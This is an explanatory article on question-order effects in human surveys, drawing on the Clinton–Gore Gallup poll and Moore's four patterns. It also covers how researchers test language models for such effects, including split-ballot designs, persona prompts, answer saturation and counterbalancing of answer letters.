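# Survey question-order effects in people and in language models

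## What is a question-order effect?

A question-order effect is a change in the answers to a survey question caused by which question came before it. Survey researchers have recorded such effects since at least the 1940s. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses as its running example a poll by the American polling company Gallup, conducted on 6–7 September 1997. Gallup asked 1,002 people, "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and the same question about Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president. Half the respondents heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first.

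| Share answering yes | Question came first | Question came second | Order shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | +7 points |
| Gore | 68% | 60% | −8 points |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points | |

Gore led Clinton by 18 points when we compare the answers people gave about whichever man came first, but by only 3 when we compare the answers about whichever man came second. Within each half of the sample, the lead was about the same: 10 points when Clinton came first (60 against 50) and 11 when Gore did (68 against 57). A pollster who had used only one order would have published an ordinary-looking gap of 10 or 11 points and could not have told from the data that the order had mattered.

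Researchers can detect the effect with a split-ballot design, which gives random halves of the sample different versions of the survey. Here, the versions ask the same two questions in opposite orders. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, explains that random assignment makes the halves alike except for chance variation, so a significant difference between their answers must come from the versions. The comparison has to be between groups because nobody can answer the Clinton question fresh after already answering it. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 6 points only one time in twenty. Shifts of 7 and 8 points are therefore probably real, though either could be several points too large or too small.

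The last column of the table shows the order shift, which is the share answering yes when the question comes second minus the share answering yes when it comes first. The shift is 57 − 50 = +7 points for Clinton and 60 − 68 = −8 points for Gore. Kang (2026) applies the same subtraction to language models in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*.

The size of the shift depends on whether the calculation includes people in the Gallup poll who answered neither yes nor no. Wang and Busemeyer exclude them. Clinton then goes from about 53% to 59% and Gore from 76% to 67%, shifts of +5 and −9 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The pattern is the same, but a researcher who makes a model choose between Yes and No should compare its results with these figures, because the model could not answer "don't know".

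### Assimilation, contrast, part-whole effects and even-handedness

Assimilation means that the answer to the second question moves toward the first answer, or toward the subject of the first question. A diner who has just praised the starter may rate the main course a little more kindly than one whom the waiter asks about the main course alone. The Clinton–Gore result is assimilation on both sides: Clinton gained by following a man whom more people trusted, and Gore lost by following one whom fewer did. (David Moore, whose 2002 review of Gallup's order experiments is the source of the example, called it a consistency effect, one of four patterns in that review.)

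In a contrast effect, the second answer shifts away from the first answer or its subject. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) gives the everyday example of lifting weights. A metal block of medium weight feels light right after a very heavy one and heavy right after a very light one.

A part-whole effect is an order effect between a specific question and a general question that covers it. Suppose a friend asks how your new job is going and then how your life is going. Some people would leave the job out of their second answer because they have already discussed it, while others would let it influence the whole answer. When a survey asks about happiness with one's marriage before happiness overall, people tend to leave the marriage out of the general rating, with some exceptions, according to Pew Research Center.

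The norm of even-handedness, also called the norm of reciprocity, is people's sense that they should grant one side what they have just granted the other. A parent who has let the older child stay up late, for example, then finds it hard to refuse the younger one. The norm also applies to refusals, so people who have just denied something to a group they dislike may feel bound to deny it to a group they favour.

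More than one of these four terms can apply to the same result. Assimilation and contrast describe the direction of a change, "part-whole" describes how the two questions are related, and even-handedness is a proposed reason for the change. For example, when people who have just been asked about campaign spending by labour unions become more willing to allow it for businesses, the direction is assimilation and the likely reason is even-handedness.

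Published labels are not always consistent either. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 88% of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country when they were first asked about George W. Bush's performance as president, compared with 78% when they were not. The guide calls this a contrast effect. But Bush was very unpopular by then, and opinion of the country moved toward opinion of the president, which is the direction of assimilation. It is safer to classify an effect by the way the answers moved than by the label a study gives it.

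### Shares and correlations

Question order can also change the correlation between two answers, even when the share of people saying yes to each question stays the same. Suppose half of all respondents say yes to each question, whichever comes first. In one order, 25% say yes to both, as expected if the answers were unrelated. In the other order, 40% say yes to both. Both order shifts are zero, but the correlation between the answers rises from 0 to 0.6.

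This can happen when an earlier question pushes different people in different directions. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, calls an order effect conditional when it occurs only among people who gave a certain answer to the first question, or when its direction depends on that answer. For example, after the marriage question, happily married people may report a happier life and unhappily married people a less happy one, so the two shifts offset each other in the average. Smith also describes associational effects, in which people use the first question as a frame for judging the second, so their two answers become more closely related. Some classic part-whole results are associational and don't change the share of people who give each answer.

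The Clinton–Gore poll is the reverse case. Both shares moved, but the correlation between the two judgments barely changed. It was 0.57 with Clinton first and 0.55 with Gore first, calculated from the full table of answers that Wang and Busemeyer print. The proportion of people giving two different answers also hardly changed (about 22% in both orders), a regularity that has since been studied in its own right. Testing only the shares, or only the correlations, can therefore miss an order effect.

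### Why order matters to people, and how often

An earlier question can bring to mind considerations that people would not otherwise have used in answering a later one. Smith found that respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, expressed less trust in others when the trust question followed three questions on crime control than when it followed questions on jobs, homosexuality and how exciting life is. Smith's explanation is that the crime questions made respondents think of untrustworthy people, which is plausible but unproven.

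An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. In October 2003, before same-sex marriage was legal throughout the United States, Pew Research Center asked about legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the same rights as married couples. Support was 45% when the question came right after one about same-sex marriage and 37% when it did not. Respondents may have seen the agreements as moderate compared with marriage. The order did not significantly affect answers to the marriage question.

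Question order can also change what people think a question means. In conversation, someone who asks "How are you doing?" twice in a row doesn't expect the same answer twice. Respondents bring that expectation to a questionnaire, so when a broad question follows a narrow one, they may think it asks about everything except what they have just said. This is the usual explanation for why people who have just been asked about their marriage leave it out when they rate their general happiness.

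It is often hard to tell which of these is at work. Stark and colleagues discuss one of the best-replicated order effects. In 1979, Americans were 12.6 points less willing to allow abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had first answered about a serious defect in the baby. The first reason may have made the second look weak, or respondents may have taken the second question to exclude birth defects. Both explanations require people to find the birth defect the stronger reason. But when Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people supported abortion about equally for either reason, so the cause is still unresolved.

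The same replication, which covered 12 countries and 25,640 respondents between 2013 and 2015, is a good guide to the size of question-order effects. Support for abortion in the no-more-children case dropped by 3 to 21 points in every sample except the Japanese one, with most drops near 10. The replication's other experiment, on whether unions and businesses may spend money on election campaigns, produced smaller shifts. The statistically significant ones were between 4 and 6 points, and none of them were in the German, Norwegian and Swedish samples, where people already viewed the two groups about equally. Much larger effects are unusual, though a 1948 experiment on admitting foreign reporters produced a shift of 36 points.

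These pairs became classics because they showed an order effect, so they make such effects look more common than they are. Smith instead searched the 1988 and 1989 General Social Surveys, in which random subsamples received partly different sequences of questions, for effects that nobody had set out to produce. Among the items whose neighbouring questions differed, 3.6% in 1988 and 3.4% in 1989 showed a significant difference after adjustment for the sample design, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Smith then examined 29 candidate questions individually and judged that 11 or 12 probably did show a real effect. Order therefore doesn't affect most questions, and the effects are concentrated in closely related pairs. To imitate human respondents convincingly, a language model would also have to show no order effect on most questions.

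### How a language model produces a survey answer

A language model is a program trained to predict text. It processes text in pieces called tokens (a short word such as "Yes" is usually one token) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called sampling, and it can produce different answers to the same question on different runs.

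This gives researchers two ways to get something like a survey percentage. They can ask the same question many times and count the replies, or they can read the probabilities at the point where the answer is due. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing 0.45 by the combined 0.75 gives 60%, which the researcher treats as the share saying yes. Kang stresses that treating it this way is an assumption. A 60% in a Gallup poll comes from several hundred people who said yes and others who said no, while the model's 60% is one system's division of probability between two words. The calculation makes the two shares add up to 100% whether or not they reflect anything like a spread of opinion.

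A language model can show order effects within a conversation because the software gives it the whole exchange before each reply, so it computes its second answer from text that includes the first question and answer. If the researcher starts a new conversation for every question and carries nothing over, every question comes first and no order effect can arise. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, prepares pairs of conversations that are identical except for one token, the model's own earlier "Yes" or "No", so any difference in the next answer must come from that token. Researchers cannot do this with people, because they cannot repeat an interview with the same respondent and change only one word.

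The kind of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, and it continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and reply as an assistant, which produces the instruction-tuned models people use in chat products. An instruction-tuned model may put nearly all its probability on one answer, which is called saturation. Kang found saturation with most of the question pairs in a small trial, and it leaves little spread to compare with a human sample.

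Researchers use persona prompts to get answers that resemble the public's rather than an assistant's. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person or as a typical respondent. Armstrong's main prompt instructs the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Other prompts specify traits such as age, region or party. Using a model this way in place of human respondents is called silicon sampling.

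*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes simulated respondents, run on Google's Gemini, that fill in a whole media-use questionnaire in a single call to the model. When the researchers shuffled the items, the average error against the real Korean survey fell from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the results for some items shifted by about as much as the average error itself. The model still overestimated and underestimated the same behaviours as before. Because the researchers reordered the whole questionnaire at once, the comparison cannot show which question affected which, unlike a split-ballot experiment on one pair of questions.

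Testing a pair of questions that shows no order effect in people can be just as useful. In an affordable-housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) randomised whether the question about the nearer or the farther location came first. The order did not detectably change the estimated effect of distance among people, but it did in each of the four language models for which the study reports the same estimate. The study did not directly compare the models with the people statistically, so it does not establish that the models were more sensitive to question order.

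### Question order and option order

Question-order effects are easily confused with response-order effects, which come from the order of the answer options. If a pollster reads out "approve or disapprove" to half the sample and "disapprove or approve" to the other half, any difference between the two halves' answers is a response-order effect, and it can occur in a survey with only one question. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 Gallup telephone experiments of this type and found mostly recency effects, in which people favoured the option they heard last. According to Pew Research Center, people lean toward the options at the top of the list when they read them on paper or on a screen.

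Language models can be far more sensitive to the direction of an answer scale than people usually are. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale in half of its runs and converted those answers back to the original direction. The average answer still differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests that the small size of its model, Phi-3-mini, may be part of the reason.

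A bias of that size can be mistaken for a question-order effect. If a model favours the last option, and the layout of the options changes along with the order of the questions, the preference will produce an order shift unrelated to the earlier question. Keeping the layout identical in both orders removes this error, but it does not make the answers trustworthy, since a model that picks the last option regardless of the question will show an order shift of zero.

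## How are question-order experiments run on language models?

In a question-order experiment on a language model, as in a split-ballot survey, the researcher asks the same two questions in both orders and compares the answers. The researcher must also make decisions that never arise in surveys of people, such as whether to give the model both questions at once and whether to have it write its own answer to the first. These decisions vary considerably across five published experiments.

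Two of these experiments use question pairs from research on people. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that re-ran well-known psychology experiments. One of the 14 is an order experiment that asks how satisfied people are with their relationship and with their life as a whole. In July 2026, Kang tested 18 question pairs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small instruction-tuned model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

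The other three studies test order effects less directly. Armstrong varies the model's earlier answer and measures the effect on the next one. The housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* and the media-use survey in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* vary the question order, but they don't use a classic question pair.

| Experiment | Model | How the model gets the questions | First answer | Persona |
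|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Both in one text | Model's own | None |
| Kang | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | One after the other | Each option in turn, then weighted | None, or an average American |
| Armstrong | 22 open-weight models | One after the other | Fixed to Yes or No | A randomly selected adult |
| *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* | 8 open-weight models | Both locations in one session | Model's own | 9 combinations of party and housing tenure |
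| *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* | Gemini | Whole questionnaire in one call | Model's own | 1,144 described people |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which gives researchers full access to its probabilities. Only the Korean study used a recent commercial model. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published split-ballot test of a classic question pair on a frontier model, so the evidence on classic pairs comes from one old model and one small one.

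### Both questions at once, or one after the other?

*QSTN* (2025) presents software for giving questionnaires to language models in three modes. In single-item mode, each question starts a new conversation. In battery mode, all the questions go into one prompt and the model answers them in one reply. In sequential mode, the model gets the questions one at a time in the same conversation and answers each before the next.

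Single-item mode cannot show an order effect because every question comes first. The model computes the same probabilities in both halves of the experiment, so any difference in the answers between the halves is sampling noise.

Single-item mode also cannot show how one answer depends on the other. If a model says yes to one question 60% of the time and to the other 50% of the time, it will say yes to both about 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). The same multiplication applies to any two questions, in either order. Kang rejects this way of combining answers because it cannot capture dependence between them. Personas can add a correlation, since a conservative persona may answer both questions conservatively, but they cannot add an order effect.

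A subtler problem with battery mode is that the model can receive the second question before it answers the first, unlike a person in a telephone interview. The prompts that Park and colleagues used put the whole questionnaire before the space for the answers, so the model computes its first answer from text that already includes the second question.

With people, that difference can determine whether question order affects the answers. *How does question order impact survey responses?* (Jones, 2024) describes an experiment by the polling company YouGov in which 2,000 adults rated the Democratic and Republican parties on a seven-point scale. When the parties appeared one at a time, people rated their own party about half a point lower if they had just rated the other one. When both parties were on the same screen, the order made no significant difference. Whether language models behave similarly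 is an open question, but if they do, battery mode could hide an effect that would appear in successive turns.

There is evidence that the way a survey is presented changes models' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, fill in a 68-item Lithuanian workplace survey as 30 employees described to them. The models got the survey in one call, in three calls (roughly one per questionnaire) or in 12 calls (one per subscale, a group of items that measure the same thing). The researchers measured how much subscale scores changed across these formats with Cohen's d, which divides a difference by a measure of spread.

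Going from one call to three changed the scores by an average d of 0.24 to 0.35, depending on the model. Going to 12 calls changed them more, with d reaching 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. Repeating a run gives a d of about 0.09 with 100 personas, which would be roughly 0.16 with 30, so the smaller changes are not far above noise.

Every call included the description of the employee, so the versions differed mainly in which other items the model had in its context. Because the items stayed in the same order, this tests presentation, not question order. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider the 12-call version closest to a person working through a series of short pages. That seems doubtful, since a person remembers the earlier pages and a model in a new call doesn't have the earlier items in its context.

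Asking the questions in successive turns is the closest match to an interview, and both Kang and Armstrong do this. Kang also warns against pasting the earlier exchange into a single message. Chat software marks which parts of a conversation the user wrote and which the model wrote, so pasting changes the text the model receives and may change its answer.

### The model's own first answer, or a fixed one?

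The simplest method is to let the model answer the first question, as a person would, and then ask the next one. This produces little data on what follows rare answers. If a model says yes 99% of the time, 520 runs will produce only about five conversations that begin with a no, which is too few to show how a no affects later answers.

A researcher who writes the first answer into the conversation can study the effects of a Yes and a No equally well. Armstrong does this for 3,600 question pairs, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by another question about chess, and compares the second answer after a Yes with the second answer after a No. The comparison shows how strongly the second answer depends on the first. It does not measure an order shift, because the second question follows the first in both conditions.

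Fixing the answer can also insert one that the model would almost never have given. Armstrong's comparison gives equal weight to the model's usual first answer and to one it would give once in a thousand runs. Kang avoids this by weighting each answer by its probability.

### Counting replies or reading probabilities?

Park and colleagues counted the model's replies over repeated runs. They ran each of the 14 studies about 1,000 times, and the order experiment 520 times in each order, at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the software picks a token. A temperature of T raises the odds between two answers to the power of 1/T, so a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1 at a temperature of 2, and about 9,800 to 1 at 0.5.

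Counting answers works with any model, including commercial ones whose probabilities aren't available, but it is subject to sampling error. With 520 runs in each order, the margin of error is roughly 6 points, about the same as in the Gallup poll and nearly as large as the Clinton–Gore shifts. Adding runs reduces this error and costs far less than adding survey respondents.

Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling error, but it requires access to those probabilities and answers that are one token long. For selected question pairs, Kang also sampled 200 pairs of answers in each order and found that the samples agreed with the probabilities.

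The model must also answer immediately, so Kang and Armstrong both turned off the "thinking" mode in which some models write out their reasoning first. Findings from immediate answers may not carry over to models that reason before they reply. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, three models gave a different answer in 21% to 35% of cases when they had to explain themselves before choosing.

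### No persona, an average one or many?

Kang ran all 18 pairs without a persona, then reran eight of them with an instruction to answer as an average adult American survey respondent in the year of the original poll, such as 1997.

The word "average" may be a problem. If 57% of Americans would say yes, the best guess about an average American's answer is always yes, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly and give the majority answer with near certainty. Armstrong's "randomly selected adult" is better here, because the correct probability of a yes is then 57%.

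Using many personas is closer to surveying a population. In the housing experiment, each model answered 40 times for every combination of three party identities, three kinds of housing tenure and two question orders, or 720 times in total. The answers differed between groups but varied very little within them. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the variance within a typical group was about a tenth of the human variance. For three of the eight models, the variance was zero in at least half of the groups.

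Describing respondents in more detail doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models increasingly complete descriptions of the same employees and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to the human data. The average score was 0.67 with only gender and age, fell to 0.61 when they added job role and education, and rose to 0.70 with the full profile of 11 details.

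The persona can reverse the question-order effect. Armstrong tested the same Qwen model that Kang used. A Yes to the first question made a Yes to the second more likely in 12% of pairs under the survey prompt, and in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. A result from one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model under another.

### Kang's protocol step by step

Kang's method combines successive turns, fixed answers and probabilities. Here it is with invented numbers:

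1. Ask the first question and read the probabilities of the two answers. Suppose the model gives Yes 0.6 and No 0.4.
2. Write "Yes" into the conversation as the model's reply, ask the second question and read the probabilities again. Then go back and do the same with "No". Suppose the second question gets a Yes with probability 0.8 after a Yes and 0.3 after a No.
3. Weight each branch by the probability of its first answer. Yes to both gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and Yes then No gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. No then Yes gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and No to both gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
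4. Reverse the order of the questions and repeat.
5. Swap the answer letters, repeat everything and average the two sets of results.

These four numbers are everything a split-ballot experiment measures in one half of its sample. The share saying yes to the second question is 0.48 + 0.12 = 60%. If the same question gets 50% when it comes first, its order shift is +10 points. The disagreement probability, the chance of two different answers, is 0.12 + 0.12 = 24%. Kang is mainly interested in whether this probability is the same in both orders, a condition called the QQ equality, which nearly held in the Clinton–Gore poll.

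The letter swap in step 5 is label counterbalancing. For 13 of the 18 pairs, the model answers A or B instead of Yes or No, and every question comes with a key such as "A = Yes, B = No". Kang runs each of these pairs again with the key reversed. If the model is really choosing an answer, its choice should move to the other letter, so the swap will expose a model that merely favours the letter A. Each pair takes 12 readings, because each of the four combinations of order and key needs one reading for the first question and two for the second.

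Ten of the pairs come from human surveys and keep their original wording. Because a model may have learned the published results from its training text, Kang added copies of three pairs with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore. The total size of the order shifts differed substantially between original and copy for one of the three pairs. This was below Kang's threshold for suspecting memorisation, but three pairs are too few to rule it out. The remaining five pairs are new, and the model answers them with Yes or No.

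### When every answer is the same

Both direct tests were hampered because the models hardly varied their answers. Park and colleagues could not analyse six of their 14 studies as planned, because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a key question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, since GPT-3.5 answered questions of taste and morality as uniformly as if each had only one correct answer. For example, GPT-3.5 chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs, whereas people in Many Labs 2 were split almost evenly. The order experiment was not among the six, and it found no clear difference between the two orders.

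Random sampling and personas don't guarantee varied answers. All these runs used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model must have put almost all the probability on one answer. Park and colleagues also repeatedly asked whether it is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, giving the model personas with randomly chosen ages, religions and other traits. The model still answered no in all 982 usable runs.

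Kang's experiment has the same problem. Kang counts a pair as saturated if one answer has a probability above 99% in more than half of the readings. Without a persona, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang repeated 8 of the pairs with a persona, and 7 of those were saturated. The persona changed some answers considerably, but usually by moving the model from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the other.

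Saturation also occurs in models other than Kang's small one. In Armstrong's experiment, 19 instruction-tuned models from four families answered the second question on its own, and in about two thirds of the pairs tested they gave one answer a probability of at least 99%. Those models are all open-weight and have at most about 73 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figure may not hold for today's strongest systems.

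When a model's answer is saturated, meaning the model is nearly certain of it, an earlier question either leaves the answer unchanged or flips it completely. One of Kang's new question pairs produced an order shift of 99 points. Human shifts are mostly far smaller because an earlier question changes only some people's answers.

One way around this is to measure log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of yes against no, as Armstrong does. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% is invisible in a table of percentages, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and the same increase would move a probability from 50% to 91%. Log-odds can therefore show that an earlier answer influenced the model even when its choice stayed the same. Polls have no comparable figure, and a shift of 0.09 percentage points in one would mean nothing.

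Raising the temperature would also spread the answers out, but the researcher would then be choosing the amount of disagreement and not measuring it.

### The effect of swapping letters

When a model is nearly certain of its answers, small changes in layout can flip them. Kang's experiment with the Clinton–Gore pair compared the disagreement probability in the two question orders. The difference can range from −1 to +1, and among people it was almost exactly zero. For the model, it was −0.56 with one answer key and +0.92 with the letters swapped, a change of 1.48. Averaging the two runs gives +0.18, which hides the large differences in opposite directions.

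This was the largest such change. In 8 of the 13 lettered pairs, swapping the letters changed either this difference or the combined size of the two order shifts by more than 0.3. In four pairs, it changed the conclusion about whether the QQ equality held. Averaging over both keys stops a preference for one letter from deciding the result, but it can produce a number with no clear meaning, so a study also needs to report the results for each key.

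Park and colleagues found something similar when they reversed the answer options. GPT-3.5 identified as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order and as strongly liberal in 99.3% with the reverse order. It almost always picked the last option in both orders. Six of the nine "correct answers" they tested this way persisted after the reversal, so the position of an option does not always cause uniform answers.

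### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

Even if a model split its answers 60–40 across repeated runs, those runs would not be equivalent to a sample of people. Most people who say yes in a poll would probably say yes again tomorrow, because they hold that opinion, whereas each new run of the model has the same 60% chance of producing a yes. Kang also makes this distinction and suggests combining different personas or different models if the aim is to imitate a varied population.

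In people, the correlation between answers to two questions reflects existing opinions as well as any effect of the earlier question. If half the residents of a town trusted all politicians and half trusted none, their answers about Clinton and Gore would agree perfectly, even if an interviewer asked the two questions a year apart. When researchers run one model repeatedly without a persona, only the text of the conversation can connect the two answers, so any correlation must come from that text.

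Running a single model a thousand times also cannot reproduce the conditional effects that Smith describes, such as the one among happily and unhappily married people, unless personas or the model's own first answers create such groups. Researchers who use several personas can look for these effects, but only if they report the results for each persona separately.

### What would count as a match?

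*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) proposes testing whether simulated respondents react to context and format as people do, using the ordinary variation between a person's repeated answers as the standard. A simulated respondent whose answers vary less than a real person's therefore also fails. For question order, a convincing match would have to meet four criteria.

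The model's answers should shift in the same direction as people's. This is the easiest criterion to meet by chance. A pair of questions has two order shifts, so a model whose answers shifted at random would get both directions right one time in four.

The shifts should also be similar in size, so researchers should decide in advance how large a difference to accept. A study with few runs can easily fail to find a significant difference between a model and people, which is not evidence that they match. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* uses a better test, though not on question order. It measures how much more homeowners' support for planned housing drops than renters' when the housing is closer to home. A model counted as equivalent to people on this measure only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between model and people lay within 0.20 points of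 zero on a four-point scale. One of the eight models passed, although it overstated the overall drop in support (0.64 points, against 0.47 among people).

A model also has to match how people's answers to the two questions combine. When Clinton came first, 50% of people said yes about Clinton and 60% said yes about Gore. If everyone else is counted as a no, anywhere from 10% to 90% of respondents could have given different answers to the two questions. A model could therefore reproduce both shares and both order shifts but pair the answers in a way that no human sample does. Checking this requires the full table of people's paired answers in both orders, which many older studies did not publish.

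Finally, the model should not react to changes that people mostly ignore. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing an answer scale generally has only a modest effect on people, and few would change their opinion of Al Gore because "yes" had moved from option A to option B. If a model's answer about Gore shifts by 8 points after the Clinton question but by 50 points when the option letters are swapped, the 8-point shift is not good evidence of a human-like order effect, even though it matches the shift in people exactly.

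## Does an earlier answer make the next one more similar or more different?

In people, an earlier answer can make the next one more similar or more different. David Moore's 2002 review of Gallup experiments describes one poll in which the answers moved closer together, one in which they moved further apart, one in which both went up, and one in which both went down. *Order Effects in Sequential Measurements of Non-Commuting Psychological Observables* (2012) credits the first two patterns to the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who reported them in 1981, and the other two to Moore.

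### Moore's four patterns

In a consistency effect, the gap between the two subjects' shares of yes answers is smaller when each is asked about second than when each is asked about first, as with Clinton and Gore. In a contrast effect, the gap is larger. In an additive effect, both subjects get more yes answers when asked about second, and in a subtractive effect both get fewer.

| Pattern | Subject | Yes when first | Yes when second | Order shift |
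|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% | +5 |
| | Gore is honest | 76% | 67% | −9 |
| Contrast | Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% | −7 |
| | Dole is honest | 69% | 71% | +3 |
| Additive | Many white people dislike black people | 42% | 54% | +12 |
| | Many black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% | +10 |
| Subtractive | Rose should be eligible | 66% | 54% | −12 |
| | Jackson should be eligible | 48% | 36% | −13 |

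These figures, from Wang and Busemeyer, again exclude people who did not answer yes or no. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) reports that, with everyone included, Gingrich got 41% and Dole 60% when each was asked about first.

The contrast example is from March 1995, when Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were the Republican leaders of the House and the Senate. Dole's lead over Gingrich grew from 21 points to 31. This is the weakest of the four results because each half of the sample had only about 400 people, so Dole's rise of 3 points could easily be chance and Gingrich's fall of 7 is borderline. Frankovic's *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results* reports that opinions of Dole depended on the preceding question in a CBS News poll that year. The abortion questions that Stark and colleagues repeated in 12 countries are better evidence that contrast exists.

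In the additive example, from June 1996, Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people (only a few, many or almost all) and how many black people dislike white people. The table combines "many" and "almost all". Wang and Busemeyer repeated the experiment with 224 people in a laboratory and got larger shifts, of 23 and 15 points, in the same direction.

The subtractive example comes from July 1999, when Gallup asked whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Many respondents knew little about the players, so the interviewer first explained that Rose was accused of gambling on games and Jackson of taking money to fix the World Series. By the second question, respondents had heard about both scandals. Some of the fall in support may therefore come from the explanations rather than the earlier question.

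Additive and subtractive effects are hard to classify as either assimilation or contrast. When the question about white people's hostility came second, the share answering "many" rose from 42% to 54%. Only 46% gave that answer about black people when that question came first, so answers about white people did not simply move toward answers about black people. An earlier question about racial hostility may just make hostility of any kind easier to think of.

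### When do people assimilate and when do they contrast?

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed an influential explanation in 1992, the inclusion-exclusion model. In this model, people judge something by forming a temporary mental picture of it from whatever comes to mind and comparing that picture with a standard. An earlier question can bring to mind information that people use in either the picture or the standard. If they include the information in their picture of the next question's subject, their judgment moves toward it (assimilation). If they exclude it and use it as the standard, their judgment moves away from it (contrast).

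In one of their experiments, Schwarz and Bless had German students think about politicians involved in a scandal. The students then trusted politicians in general less but other individual politicians more. A disgraced politician is an example of the group "politicians", so the students included him in their picture of the group. Another individual politician is a separate person, so the students could only use the disgraced one as a standard of comparison, which made the other seem more trustworthy.

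The model therefore predicts assimilation when the second subject is a broad category that contains the first, and contrast when the two are separate individuals. It also predicts assimilation between two individuals when people think of them as a unit, so a pollster who introduces "the Clinton–Gore team" should get more assimilation than one who introduces two men with separate careers. Assimilation should also be weaker when people know a lot about the second subject, because one more piece of information then changes their overall impression less.

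It is harder to predict what people will treat as a unit. Clinton and Gore were running mates, which fits the assimilation in their poll, but Gingrich and Dole led the same party in Congress and their ratings moved apart. Moore attributes the assimilation to people seeing Clinton and Gore as very similar. Wang and Busemeyer's similarity index is higher for Clinton and Gore (0.84) than for Gingrich and Dole (0.66), but they calculate it from the same poll answers it is supposed to explain, so it is not independent evidence for Moore's explanation.

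A good test would keep both questions fixed and change only whether the introduction presents their subjects as a team or as rivals. Nobody appears to have run this test on a language model.

### Kang's consistency and contrast pairs

Kang's experiment on a small Qwen model appears to include three of Moore's four pairs: Clinton–Gore, a pair dated 1995 that is almost certainly Gingrich–Dole, and the racial hostility pair, with "a few" and "many" as the only answers. It also includes two questions about affirmative action, one on programmes for racial minorities and one on programmes for women. When Wang and Busemeyer asked 224 people these two questions, support for the two programmes moved closer together. Their study was too small for either shift to be convincing by itself, but an earlier national survey found the same pattern.

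Kang labels each question pair with a type of order effect, but the labels don't match Moore's. Kang labels the Gingrich–Dole pair "consistency", while Moore classes it as contrast. Kang labels the racial hostility pair "contrast", while Moore classes it as additive. The human results are a better guide than Kang's labels to how a human-like model would answer.

The table gives the results without a persona, in percentage points. The last column adds the absolute values of a pair's two shifts for each way of assigning the letters A and B to the answers. The largest possible total is 200.

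| Pair | Shifts in people | Shifts in the model, both keys averaged | Total with each answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | +5, −9 | −28, +46 | 56 and 92 |
| Gingrich, Dole | −7, +3 | +48, +50 | 96 and 100 |
| White hostility, black hostility | +12, +10 | 22 one way, 19 the other | 1 and 82 |
| Affirmative action for minorities, for women | +7, −5 | less than 1, 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Blair, Brown (copy of Clinton–Gore) | none available | +49, −31 | 156 and 5 |
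| Copy of Gingrich–Dole | none available | 0, 0 | 0 and 0 |

None of the four pairs with human results shows the human pattern. For Clinton–Gore, both shifts go in the opposite direction from the human shifts, assuming Clinton is Kang's first-listed question. That is very likely, because Blair is listed first in the copy. If Gore were first, both directions would match, but the shifts would still be about three to nine times too large. For the racial hostility pair, Kang does not specify whether "a few" or "many" counts as yes, but the two shifts have opposite signs either way, so the effect cannot be additive. The affirmative-action answers hardly changed.

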